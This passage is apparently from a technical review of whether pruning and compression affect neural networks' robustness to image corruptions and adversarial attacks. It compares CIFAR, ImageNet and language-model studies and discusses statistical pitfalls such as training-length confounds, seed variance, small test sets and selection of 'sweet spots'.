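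| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 95.1% | 73.7% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 95% sparse, fine-tuned | 93.4% | 68.0% | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| 95% sparse, learning-rate rewinding | 95.7% | 75.6% | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 95% sparse, biprop | 92.1% | 73.4% | 1.01 | 0.87 |

Biprop (explained below) gives a network that is slightly worse than the dense one on corrupted images and three points worse on clean ones. The network still ranks first on relative corruption error, because that metric subtracts the error on clean images from the error on corrupted ones. A network can therefore score better by doing worse on clean images. The robustness gap has the same weakness.

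Measuring effective robustness requires a curve fitted to many networks, but comparison with a single dense network can sometimes show whether it is positive or negative. An 80%-sparse ResNet-18 from the same study has 93.7% clean accuracy and 76.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. If the dense network lies on the curve and the curve rises with clean accuracy, the expected CIFAR-10-C accuracy at 93.7% clean accuracy is below the dense network's 73.7%, so the pruned network's effective robustness is at least 3.0 points.

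### Two studies that found harm

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) tested gradual magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights in many small steps during training. As Diffenderfer and colleagues describe the results, pruning lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C by as much as 40%, while accuracy on clean images stayed high. The loss grew with compression. The description does not make clear whether 40% is a relative loss or a loss in percentage points. A fall from 50% to 30% accuracy, for instance, is a 40% relative loss but a loss of 20 points.

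In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) similarly questioned whether clean test accuracy is enough to decide how far to prune. They found that the share of weights a network can safely lose varies a lot between tasks. In the experiments that Diffenderfer and colleagues single out, pruned ResNet-20s kept their clean accuracy but became less robust on a CIFAR-10 version of the corruption test. Training with data augmentation didn't remove the problem.

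The second study's results are harder to blame on the pruning method, because one of the methods it tested was a lottery-ticket-style approach, the kind Diffenderfer and colleagues recommend. They argue that the network was too small. They point out that pruning did more harm to the smaller networks in that study, and a ResNet-20 has only about 270,000 weights.

### Six pruning methods on the same networks

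Diffenderfer and colleagues argue that compression harms corruption robustness only with an unsuitable method or a parent that has too little surplus capacity. They tested six methods of three kinds:

- Traditional pruning, either in one shot followed by 40 epochs of fine-tuning, or gradually during training.
- Weight rewinding and learning-rate rewinding, which prune and retrain over many rounds.
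- Edge-popup and biprop, which never train the weights at all. They start from a random network and learn which weights to keep.

Their edge-popup and biprop networks also have weights with only two possible values, which makes the networks much smaller. At 95% sparsity, such a ResNet-18 takes 0.56 megabits, compared with 17.9 for a rewound one and 358 for the dense one. Edge-popup could still beat the dense networks when it kept full-precision weights, so the two-valued weights don't explain all of its gains.

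The first experiment covered five architectures, five sparsity levels and five runs of each combination, or 750 pruned networks. Rewinding gave moderate gains on CIFAR-10-C, edge-popup and biprop often gave larger ones, and traditional pruning lost robustness, especially at high sparsity. A second experiment varied the augmentation, with three runs per combination. These are the CIFAR-10-C accuracies for ResNet-18 at 95% sparsity, with the share removed allowed to differ between layers:

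| Network | No augmentation | AugMix | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 73.7% | 89.2% | 85.6% |
| One-shot pruning, fine-tuned | 68.0% | 85.4% | 81.1% |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | 73.0% | 87.2% | 83.7% |
| Weight rewinding | 74.3% | 89.7% | 86.0% |
| Learning-rate rewinding | 75.6% | 89.6% | 86.3% |
| Edge-popup | 73.4% | 85.7% | 83.9% |
| Biprop | 73.4% | 84.7% | 83.1% |

AugMix blends each training image with randomly altered copies of itself, and excludes alterations used in the benchmark. The Gaussian option adds random noise to the training images half the time.

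The two traditional methods do worse than the dense network in every column, which matches the direction of the effect that Hooker's team found. But the effect is much smaller here. Without augmentation, gradual magnitude pruning does only 0.7 points worse, whereas the losses on ImageNet-C were large. CIFAR-10 is an easier task, and a ResNet-18 has more spare capacity on it.

Both rewinding methods beat the dense network in every column, by 0.4 to 1.9 points. The case for edge-popup and biprop is weaker. Without augmentation, they do better at lower sparsity or in larger networks, and an edge-popup WideResNet at 90% sparsity gained 3.6 points. With AugMix, the gains nearly disappear. The only remaining gain across the four architectures in the second experiment is 0.2 points, for a ResNet-50. An engineer who cares about corruptions would use augmentation, so these two methods' results without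 augmentation are mostly of scientific interest.

Augmentation also has a much larger effect than pruning. AugMix adds 15.5 points to the dense ResNet-18, while the best pruned network in the table adds 1.9 without augmentation. If the parent and the pruned network are trained with different augmentation, that difference could therefore hide any effect of sparsity.

The average can also hide large changes in opposite directions. Training with Gaussian noise raises the dense network's accuracy under that noise from 46.5% to 91.3%, but lowers its accuracy under altered contrast from 78.2% to 70.6%. Part of the improvement in the average comes from training on a corruption that is also in the test.

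To look beyond the 15 corruptions, Diffenderfer and colleagues added wave patterns of a single frequency to the test images:

$$x' = x + r\,\varepsilon\,U_{ij}, \qquad r \in \{-1, 1\}.$$

Here $U_{ij}$ is one wave pattern, $r$ is a random sign and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength. Repeating the test for every frequency gives a map of the errors. On a small VGG-style network at 80% sparsity, edge-popup and biprop reduced errors at nearly all frequencies, by up to 50 points. Traditional pruning increased errors by about 10 points at some frequencies. So the differences between methods aren't limited to the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. But this network, too, shows the methods at their best, because it was trained without the augmentation that later removed most of the gains.

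### A larger parent or longer training?

The second experiment allows a rough check of the claim about surplus capacity. The last two columns show how much CIFAR-10-C accuracy at 95% sparsity differs from the dense network's, without augmentation. The weight counts are calculated from each dense network's memory size, at 32 bits per weight.

| Architecture | Weights before pruning | Dense network | Learning-rate rewinding | Edge-popup |
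|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-29 | 4.8 million | 71.2% | +0.9 | −2.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 73.7% | +1.9 | −0.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 74.4% | +1.3 | +2.2 |
| WideResNet-18-2 | 44.7 million | 74.6% | +2.5 | +1.3 |

Larger parent networks tend to do better, particularly with edge-popup, although neither column rises steadily. Even the smallest network here has almost 18 times as many weights as a ResNet-20, so *Lost in Pruning* plausibly tested networks with little spare capacity.

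However, the claim that a suitable method can preserve or improve robustness given a large enough parent is hard to refute, because it doesn't specify in advance which methods are suitable or how large is enough. Any bad result could be blamed on the method or the parent instead. The theorem offered in support also proves less than the experiments suggest. It shows that a random network, twice as deep as a given dense one and much wider, probably contains a two-valued subnetwork that closely approximates the dense network. The subnetwork could therefore be about as robust as the dense network, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to be more robust.

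The bigger difficulty is that Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the networks for different lengths of time. They trained the dense ResNets for 160 epochs and the edge-popup and biprop networks for 250. The rewound networks went back to epoch 12 after each of 13 rounds of pruning, so reaching 95% sparsity took 2,084 epochs in total, 13 times as many as the dense networks.

An appendix partly addresses this by changing one-shot pruning, one step at a time, into learning-rate rewinding. With longer fine-tuning, the 95%-sparse ResNet-18 reached 70.9% on CIFAR-10-C. Rewinding the learning rate raised that to 72.6%, and pruning over four or more rounds raised it to at least 75%. The researchers conclude that pruning in several rounds is critical. But each round also adds 148 epochs, so the improvement could come from gentler pruning or from more training. The study has no dense network trained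 for longer to help distinguish between these two explanations.

Weight rewinding gives a cleaner comparison with the dense network because its final weights have had only about as much training. Its gain without augmentation is 0.6 points, compared with 1.9 for learning-rate rewinding. This difference is consistent with longer training explaining much of the larger gain, but the two methods also start from different weights.

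A smaller mismatch favors the dense network instead. The dense ResNet-18 used the PreAct variant, which the team chose because it was more accurate and more robust, while the rewound ones used the regular design. The results for ResNet-18 may therefore understate the gains from rewinding.

The paper's record scores come from ensembles, which combine the predictions of several pruned networks, so testing them fairly requires a different control. Six WideResNets at 95% sparsity reached 92.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 89.3% for a single dense one trained with AugMix. Together the six have only 30% of the dense network's weights, so the ensemble does save memory. But it also mixes two kinds of augmentation and selects which of its networks to use based on each batch of 100 test images. An ensemble of small dense networks with the same selection rule would show how much sparsity contributed.

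### Corruption results since 2023

In *When Layers Play the Lottery, all Tickets Win at Initialization*, Jordao, Araújo and colleagues (2023) removed whole layers from ResNet32 and ResNet56. They report that the pruned networks were more robust than the dense ones on corrupted CIFAR images and on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set. In one version of the method, they removed the layers before any training and then trained the remaining network for the standard number of epochs, which eliminates the training confound. But a network pruned this way is a shallower dense network, so the result is better evidence about depth than about sparsity.

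*Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct test. In dynamic sparse training, the network is sparse from the start. It periodically drops some weak connections and grows the same number elsewhere, so the total stays constant while the arrangement changes. Because there is no parent network or retraining stage, a dense network trained from scratch is a natural control. The study reports that sparse networks consistently beat dense ones on corrupted images and videos at sparsities of 10% to 50%, without using more training resources. This is better evidence than the rewinding results that sparsity itself helps. However, it covers only mild sparsity and doesn't show that deleting 95% of a trained network's weights is safe.

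*SAFE* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is one of two pruning papers from 2025 that report CIFAR-10-C scores without a dense network for comparison. Its method looks for weights that are both sparse and "flat", meaning that small changes to them barely raise the loss, and the paper compares it with plain ADMM pruning. At severity 3, SAFE scores 73.98% and ADMM 70.06% at 90% sparsity, and they score 66.02% and 59.21% at 99%. These results support SAFE as a pruning method but don't show whether either pruned network is more or less robust than a dense one. The dense ResNet-18's 73.7% isn't a comparable baseline, because it averages 15 corruptions at all five severities, while SAFE's 73.98% averages 19 corruptions at severity 3 only.

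*S2AP* (Piras et al.) applies a related idea to the importance scores that HARP and HYDRA use to choose weights. This improved accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at severity 3 in 22 of 24 settings, usually by less than a point. The paper's unmodified HARP and HYDRA networks are more informative here because they show what happens between moderate and extreme sparsity. The paper doesn't specify whether the corruption results come from its adversarially or ordinarily trained networks, so the table shows the change in clean accuracy for both.

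| Network and method | Corrupted, 80% sparse | Corrupted, 99% sparse | Change | Clean change, adversarial training | Clean change, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, HARP | 72.52% | 68.52% | −4.00 | −0.54 | −2.43 |
| ResNet18, HYDRA | 71.75% | 65.41% | −6.34 | −0.22 | −4.68 |
| VGG16, HARP | 70.07% | 66.89% | −3.18 | −0.64 | −1.21 |
| VGG16, HYDRA | 68.84% | 59.09% | −9.75 | −2.00 | −5.14 |

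On either reading, accuracy on corrupted images falls further than clean accuracy in all four rows. Hooker and Liebenwein worried about this pattern, and here it appears within a single pruning method, with every network trained for the same number of epochs. A gain over the dense parent at 80% sparsity is still possible.

### Compressed language models

The early language results resemble Hooker's. *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) studied BERT, a text model from before the chatbot era, compressed by pruning and by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. The compressed models did about as well as the original on ordinary test data but clearly worse on shifted and adversarially chosen text. They relied more on shortcuts, such as words that happen to appear with one answer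 in the training data, and did poorly on examples where those shortcuts fail.

In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) applied five compression methods to three large language models and scored the compressed models on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including robustness to adversarial and out-of-distribution text. Quantization to 4 bits per weight largely preserved the original scores, but quantization to 3 bits reduced them severely. Pruning half of the weights also lowered trustworthiness significantly. Moderate quantization improved some scores, such as those for ethics and fairness.

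These results for language models don't carry over directly to image networks, or vice versa. Retraining a large language model takes a lot of compute, so most methods prune it after training and adjust it, if at all, using a small sample of text called a calibration set. This makes the comparison with the parent cleaner in one respect, because the compressed model hasn't had thousands of extra training steps, but it also leaves damage that retraining mostly repairs in image networks. Removing half the weights can badly damage a language model but would barely affect a retrained ResNet.

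Lee and colleagues give an example from 2025. They pruned Llama models using 128 passages from C4, a large collection of web text, and tested them on other C4 text and on WikiText-2, which comes from Wikipedia. The score is perplexity, which rises as the model assigns lower probability to the actual next word:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(\text{word}_i \mid \text{earlier words})\Big)$$

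SparseGPT, one of the methods compared, adjusts the remaining weights to keep each layer's output on the calibration text close to the original. Magnitude pruning uses no calibration text. The results are for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The last two columns are calculated.

| Model | WikiText-2 | C4 | WikiText-2, relative to dense | C4, relative to dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 5.47 | 7.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
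| SparseGPT, 50% sparse | 6.99 | 9.20 | 1.28 | 1.27 |
| Magnitude, 50% sparse | 16.03 | 21.33 | 2.93 | 2.94 |
| SparseGPT, 60% sparse | 10.19 | 12.86 | 1.86 | 1.77 |
| Magnitude, 60% sparse | 1,864 | 2,043 | 341 | 281 |

At 60% sparsity, SparseGPT's perplexity rises more on WikiText-2 than on C4, the source of its calibration text. Magnitude pruning uses no calibration text and shows the same pattern, so the shift away from C4 probably doesn't explain the difference. WikiText-2 may instead be harder for a damaged model. Repeating the comparison with WikiText as the calibration text would be a better test. Perplexity also measures only how well a model predicts text, and a model with good perplexity may still answer shifted questions badly.

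Overall accuracy can hide changes in language models, just as it can in image models. In *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues show that a compressed language model can match the original's accuracy while many individual answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

The last problem arises because language models can refuse, ramble or produce nothing usable, whereas an image classifier always has to choose a class. Suppose a fairness test has 100 prompts, and the original model answers all of them and gives 10 biased answers. After compression, the model produces gibberish on 40 prompts and gives 6 biased answers to the other 60. The share of prompts with a biased answer falls from 10% to 6%, but the share of usable answers that are biased stays at 10%. This could explain some of the improvements reported for compressed models. Readers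 could check if studies published the share of prompts that got a usable answer alongside the score.

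## Telling a real difference from chance

If a researcher repeated a comparison with the same design, the measured difference between the pruned and dense networks would still change slightly. This variation is the term $e$ in the earlier sum, and it comes from the choice of test images, the training seed (a number that fixes a run's random choices) and the random starting point of attacks such as PGD.

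### The number of test images

Suppose a network's true robust accuracy is $A$ and the test uses $n$ randomly chosen images. The typical size of the sampling error, called the standard error, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}} .$$

At 35% robust accuracy, the standard error is about 3.0 percentage points with 256 images, 1.5 with 1,000 and 0.5 with 10,000. As a rule of thumb, an effect smaller than two standard errors could easily be chance. Small test sets remain common because strong attacks are slow. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports AutoAttack results on 1,024 images, and Croce and Hein used 1,000 for ImageNet when they introduced the attack.

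Merkle and colleagues tested their ResNet18 on 256 images and averaged the results over five seeds. With the pruning method they present in detail, the largest gain came from removing half the weights. Accuracy under an $L_0$ attack that could change 170 pixels rose from 27.66% to 31.02%. That 3.36-point gain is fewer than nine extra images classified correctly per run, and the standard error of a single run at that accuracy is 2.8 points.

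Averaging five seeds helps less than it seems to, because all five networks face the same 256 images. If those images happen to be easy, they are easy for every network. Let $p_i$ be the share of training runs in which the network withstands the attack on image $i$. The variance (the squared standard error) of an average over $S$ runs is then roughly

$$\frac{\text{variance of } p_i \text{ between images}}{n} + \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{nS} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S},$$

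where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ measures how much whole networks differ in quality from run to run. More seeds shrink the last two terms but not the first. In an invented example, 25% of images are robust in every run, 20% in half the runs and 55% in none, so average robust accuracy is 35%. With 256 images and no differences in overall quality, five seeds lower the standard error from 3.0 points to 2.7. Even a thousand seeds would leave it at 2.6.

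### Comparing both networks on the same images

Testing both networks on the same images helps more, because an easy set of images raises both scores. Only images on which the networks disagree affect the difference. If $b$ is the share of images that only the pruned network gets right under attack, and $c$ the share that only the dense network gets right, then

$$D = b - c, \qquad \text{SE}(D) = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}} .$$

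Suppose the dense network scores 35%, the pruned one scores 38%, and they disagree on 15% of the images, with $b = 9\%$ and $c = 6\%$. If both are tested on the same 256 images, the standard error of the three-point gain is 2.4 points, compared with 4.3 if each is tested on a separate set of 256. The table shows how the standard error depends on the share of disagreements.

| Images on which the networks disagree | SE with 256 images | SE with 10,000 images |
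|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |
| 15% | 2.4 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 3.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Separate images for each network | 4.3 points | 0.7 points |

With 256 images, the same three-point gain is more than twice its standard error in the first row and slightly less than its standard error in the third. Merkle and colleagues appear to have used the same images throughout, but they don't report the disagreements, so readers can't tell which row applies. With several seeds, the first step is to average each image's results over each network's runs. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the per-image differences divided by $\sqrt{n}$.

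With half the weights removed, the ResNet18 did better than its parent in nine of the 12 attack settings. These results are weaker support than 12 independent tests would be, because they all come from the same networks and images. An image that is still classified correctly under a large perturbation budget will also be classified correctly under every smaller one for the same kind of attack, at least if the attack is perfect. The evidence that heavy pruning does damage is much clearer. At a compression ratio of 16, accuracy under the strongest PGD attack fell by 19 points, which is about five standard errors even without pairing.

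### How much training seeds matter

Large studies of seed variance have mostly measured clean accuracy. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 with identical settings. Their test accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst differed by 1.4 points. Each network made its mistakes on somewhat different images, but the networks were almost equally good overall: Jordan estimates that on an unlimited supply of images the standard deviation would be only 0.03 points. Nearly all the variation between runs came from the middle term in the formula above.

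This result may not carry over to robustness tests. When Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.03 percentage points on ordinary images and 0.26 on sketches of the same objects. Networks trained with different seeds can therefore differ noticeably on shifted data even when their accuracy on the ordinary test is nearly the same.

Robust accuracy also varies little between seeds in two recent experiments with adversarial training. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports five runs of a ResNet18 on a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes. Accuracy under PGD ranged from 22.12% to 22.52%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points over three seeds, under an ensemble attack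 that may change 20 pixels. But if two networks each have a standard deviation of 0.7 points and their seeds are unrelated, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.0 point. A one-point gain from a single run of each would then be weak evidence of a real difference.

The variation can be far larger for normally trained networks. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small ResNets on MNIST and ten on photographs of the surface of Mars. For 100 images per dataset, they ran a verifier, which tries to prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget. On MNIST, the share of images with such a proof averaged 54.3% at a budget of 0.007, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Clean accuracy varied by only 0.06 points, partly because they stopped each run when test accuracy reached 99.4%. On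 the Mars images, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points.

Part of the MNIST figure comes from how steep the robustness curve is. The average share of proven images drops from 81.6% to 22.3% as the budget goes from 0.006 to 0.008, so a small difference in how much perturbation each network tolerates produces a large difference in score. The verifier can also run out of time on an image that is robust. These figures therefore can't be used to estimate how much accuracy under attack varies. But ordinary training, which many of the pruning studies used, doesn't optimize for robustness, so it may leave more of a network's robustness to chance.

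Researchers can measure seed variation directly by training several pairs of networks and calculating the difference in each pair. If the average of $S$ differences is $\bar d$ and their standard deviation is $s_d$, a 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{S}},$$

where $t$ is 4.30 for three pairs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) shows how little three seeds can settle. Two versions of an image classifier differed by an average of 0.03 points, but the interval ran from −1.79 to +1.72. If $s_d$ stayed the same, ten seeds would narrow it to about half a point either way. The interval covers only seed variation, since the test images don't change.

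### The attack's random start

Random starts usually matter less. Suppose that for 2% of the images, an attack succeeds in only half of its runs. The score would then vary by about 0.07 points on 10,000 images and 0.4 on 256. Running the attack several times and counting an image as robust only if every run fails reduces this noise. It can also lower the score, so both networks need the same number of runs. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack uses no random restarts in its cross-entropy attack and runs its random search only once, so its scores can shift slightly between repeated tests.

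*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) roughly compares the three sources, using distances to adversarial examples rather than accuracy. For one test image, changing the random seed for sampling adversarial examples shifted the average distance by less than 1%. On MNIST, the distance for one image varied less across five training seeds than distances varied across images within one network.

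### A placebo test

To see how much results vary by chance, a pruning study can compare groups of dense networks that had identical training, since any difference between those groups is chance. Merkle and colleagues happen to have published such a comparison, because they trained a new set of five ResNet18s for each of their nine pruning methods. The table gives average clean accuracy before pruning and after the removal of half the weights.

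| Method the group was about to undergo | Unpruned | Half removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude, global, filters | 85.37% | 86.37% | +1.00 |
| Magnitude, global, kernels | 84.43% | 86.35% | +1.92 |
| Magnitude, global, single weights | 85.57% | 86.21% | +0.64 |
| Magnitude, local, filters | 85.79% | 86.66% | +0.87 |
| Magnitude, local, kernels | 85.14% | 86.08% | +0.94 |
| Magnitude, local, single weights | 85.44% | 86.07% | +0.63 |
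| Random, local, filters | 86.31% | 86.26% | −0.05 |
| Random, local, kernels | 85.22% | 86.67% | +1.45 |
| Random, local, single weights | 84.96% | 87.05% | +2.09 |

Even after averaging five seeds, the unpruned groups range from 84.43% to 86.31%, a spread of 1.88 points among networks that differ only by chance. The two groups with the lowest starting accuracy gained the most from pruning, and the group with the highest was the only one that didn't gain. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, because an unpruned network that scores low by chance makes pruning look more helpful than it is, and one that scores high by chance makes it look less helpful.

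Clean accuracy rose by an average of 1.05 points across all nine groups, with a standard error of 0.22, so the improvement is probably real. But the choice of which weights to prune doesn't seem to explain it, because the three random methods gained 1.2 points on average and the six magnitude methods gained 1.0. The extra round of training is a more likely cause, as it was for the randomly pruned networks of Jin and colleagues.

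A placebo test of robust accuracy would be a better way to judge the 3.36-point gain, but the paper gives the robust accuracies of the other eight groups only as curves. They probably vary more than the clean accuracies, which presumably come from a larger test set. The published clean accuracies aren't multiples of 1/1,280, so they can't be averages of five runs on 256 images.

### How a search finds "sweet spots"

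Merkle and colleagues use the term "sweet spots" for levels of pruning that shrink the network while keeping or improving its robustness. For the ResNet18 alone, nine methods, six compression ratios and 12 attack settings give 648 comparisons with an unpruned network. Some of these would show gains by chance even if pruning had no effect on robustness.

Suppose pruning has no effect and each measured difference has a standard error of two points. The best of ten independent comparisons would then show a gain of about 3.1 points on average, and there is a 40% chance that at least one would pass a one-sided 5% significance test. The 648 comparisons overlap heavily, so they offer fewer chances for a lucky result than 648 independent ones would, but picking the best one still exaggerates its benefit. The paper also advises a defender who expects a particular $L_2$ attack to choose the pruning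 method that did best against it, which means using the test images to make the choice. In its favour, the paper reports sweet spots on all four architectures, although a wide enough search would probably find some on each by chance.

The remedy is to choose the sparsity and method on validation images, fix that choice, then train new dense and pruned networks with fresh seeds and test them once on images that played no part in the choice. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a paper from another field, shows why fresh seeds matter. It compares two ways of making a model harder to retrain for harmful purposes. In the first run, one method did better in two of the test conditions, but the other did better in both conditions with each of two new seeds.

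Choosing the best seed is another form of selection. Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test set in half and found that the top quarter of networks on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Le and Cao did the same with certified robustness and found that the correlation between the halves was at least 0.97 on MNIST but as low as 0.31 on the Mars images. They advise against picking the best seed. That seems too strict for an engineer who has to deploy one network and can check it on new images, but it is right for a study of pruning, because one lucky network is not evidence of how well the method works.

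### Unequal tuning and failed reproductions

Tuning one network more than the other gives it more chances to score well by luck. If a researcher tries 20 settings for a new pruning method and one for the dense network, the pruned network's score is the best of 20 runs. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, luck alone would add about 0.9 points on average, and better settings could add more. Researchers can remove most of this advantage by giving both networks the same number of trials and using validation data to choose the best trial for each.

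Rerunning someone else's method can produce much larger discrepancies. When Piras and colleagues ran the available code for their benchmark, they missed the published CIFAR-10 results of MAD by about 5 points and those of RST by about 15. (RST searches for a robust subnetwork among random weights without training them.) They couldn't get two other published implementations to work at all. The seed variation seen in adversarially trained networks is too small to explain a 15-point shortfall. More likely causes are different settings, an error in the code or an overestimate in the original paper. The team invited the original researchers to supply their trained networks, which would help identify the cause.

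A researcher who reran RST as a baseline and got the lower score could, in good faith, report a 15-point advantage for a new method. Researchers should therefore report each baseline's published score beside their rerun score, and explain any large gap before claiming an improvement.

The benchmark also doesn't measure seed variation, because it contains only one network for each setting. Some of its SVHN results look like failed or unlucky training. FlyingBird's ResNet18 scores 39.81% at 90% sparsity, 47.43% at 95% and 41.80% at 99%. No other method gains more than 1.2 points between 90% and 95% on that network. TwinRep's structured version rises from 37.33% at 50% sparsity to 45.28% at 75%. These scores come from the full test set, so sampling error can't explain jumps of almost eight points. But both jumps might disappear if the less sparse networks were trained again, so they are weak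 evidence that removing more weights makes a network much more robust.

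## Auditing three conflicting studies and designing a better one

Three of the studies in the opening table pruned networks that had ordinary training and reached different conclusions. *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2018) found pruned networks easier to fool. Guo and colleagues found moderately sparse networks harder to fool, and *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness* (Jordao and Pedrini) presents pruning as a defence. None compared the pruned networks with a dense network trained for equally long.

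### Heavy pruning and weaker networks

Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer CNN on MNIST for ten epochs, removed weights or filters in one step, and fine-tuned what was left for another ten. They ranked weights by absolute size across the whole network, and filters by their average absolute weight. They reported the smallest network that kept its clean accuracy. When they removed individual weights, that network was 98% sparse, with about 3,600 of its 179,000 weights left, going by the layer sizes in the paper.

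| Network | Clean | FGSM, 0.1 | FGSM, 0.2 | FGSM, 0.3 | PGD, 0.3 | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 99.0% | 70.3% | 30.4% | 13.6% | 0.3% | 59.6% |
| 98% of weights removed | 99.0% | 47.1% | 11.3% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 59.2% |
| 75% of filters removed | 98.8% | 52.8% | 16.5% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 52.6% |

Removing 94% of a Wide ResNet's weights or 60% of its filters lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy under FGSM by 11 to 23 points. The other attacks are less informative. PGD defeated every network, so its results can't be used to compare them, and accuracy under the black-box attack was nearly the same for the dense network and the one with 98% of its weights removed (59.6% and 59.2%).

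The paper reports no repeated runs, and according to Pavlitska and colleagues, it went unpublished because its evidence was not solid enough. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the MNIST result. Guo and colleagues trained several copies of a similar network, LeNet-5, and its accuracy under FGSM was 73.9% ± 1.9 points. If Wang's network varied about as much, two single runs would typically differ by less than three points.

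Wang and colleagues suspect that pruning lowered the network's capacity. That explanation fits adversarial training better than ordinary training, where Ye and colleagues found that extra size barely helped against a strong attack. The results from Wang and colleagues do support a narrower conclusion, that a normally trained network pruned as far as its clean accuracy allows can be much weaker against FGSM than the unpruned original. They report lighter pruning only for adversarially trained networks, where the Wide ResNet gained 0.2 points under PGD after losing 70% of its weights and 0.7 points after losing half its filters.

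### Moderate pruning and stronger networks

Guo and colleagues pruned gradually, deleting a fixed share of the remaining weights in each round and then retraining the network. The share was a third for their linear classifiers. They used the same procedure for deep networks, and if they also used the same share, ten rounds would bring a network to 98.3% sparsity. They pruned every layer by the same share, except that they left the first and last layers of the CIFAR-10 networks unpruned.

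They started from ten dense networks for each of their two CIFAR-10 architectures. Accuracy under FGSM and the average perturbation needed by two $L_2$ attacks both rose with sparsity up to a threshold, then fell. These results appear as curves. The main paper does give numbers for some very sparse LeNets that other work had already produced:

| Network | FGSM accuracy, dense | FGSM accuracy, sparse | Mean DeepFool perturbation, dense | Mean DeepFool perturbation, sparse |
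|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, 98.21% sparse | 26.6% | 38.2% | 1.39 | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5, 99.07% sparse | 78.9% | 67.9% | 2.72 | 1.74 |

The sparse LeNet-300-100 is 11.6 points better under FGSM, but DeepFool needs a 20% smaller perturbation to fool it, so the choice of attack alone determines whether the network appears more or less robust. The sparse LeNet-5 is worse on both measures, in line with Wang's result for another convolutional network at a similar sparsity.

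FGSM and DeepFool are the best possible attacks on a two-class linear classifier if pixel values are unbounded, so a weak attack can't create a false gain in robustness. Sparsity helped the linear classifiers against FGSM, but their average DeepFool perturbation fell slightly after the first round of pruning, from 2.010 to 2.001. The $L_2$ gains appeared only in deep networks, where the attacks can fall short. Some of those gains may therefore have come from failed attacks, but sparsity may also affect deep networks differently.

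Guo and colleagues partly guarded against this by computing CLEVER scores, which estimate how much an image can change before any attack could succeed. However, one conference reviewer of their paper asked for results at more than one FGSM budget, and another complained that it did not explain its conflict with the earlier workshop papers.

The rise and fall still holds, at least under these attacks. It is the best supported of the three findings because it rests on repeated runs and several architectures. The cause of the rise is less certain, because sparser networks had also had more rounds of retraining.

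### Light pruning and one ResNet

Jordao and Pedrini removed filters, layers or both, usually in one step, and fine-tuned the pruned networks for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. (The "few epochs" in the paper's introduction refers to the 12 epochs used on ImageNet.) They used the same random crops and flips before and after pruning, so the earlier worry about augmentation doesn't apply. For ResNet56, they mention removing only 10% of the filters. Accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 changed as follows, in percentage points:

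| Network | Filters removed | Layers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56 | +3.68 | +3.20 | +0.36 |
| MobileNetV2 | +0.64 | +1.44 | +1.05 |
| VGG16 | −2.21 | not tested | not tested |

The average change from removing filters is +0.70 points across the three architectures, and ResNet56 accounts for the gain. Jordao and Pedrini also tried five rules for choosing which ResNet56 filters to remove, which gave gains of 3.00 to 4.29 points. These gains are weaker confirmation than they appear, because each is measured against a dense ResNet56 and the paper reports no repeated runs. If the dense network happened to score low under FGSM, every pruned version would appear to gain.

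As a control, the paper also trains the pruned ResNet56 architecture from scratch, with new random weights. Trained for as many epochs as the dense network, it gained 3.64 points under FGSM, nearly the same as the 3.68 gained by the pruned and fine-tuned network. With twice as many epochs, it gained only 1.64. The slightly thinner shape may resist FGSM better, or the dense network may have had an unlucky run. Either way, inherited weights and longer training explain little of the gain, at least under FGSM.

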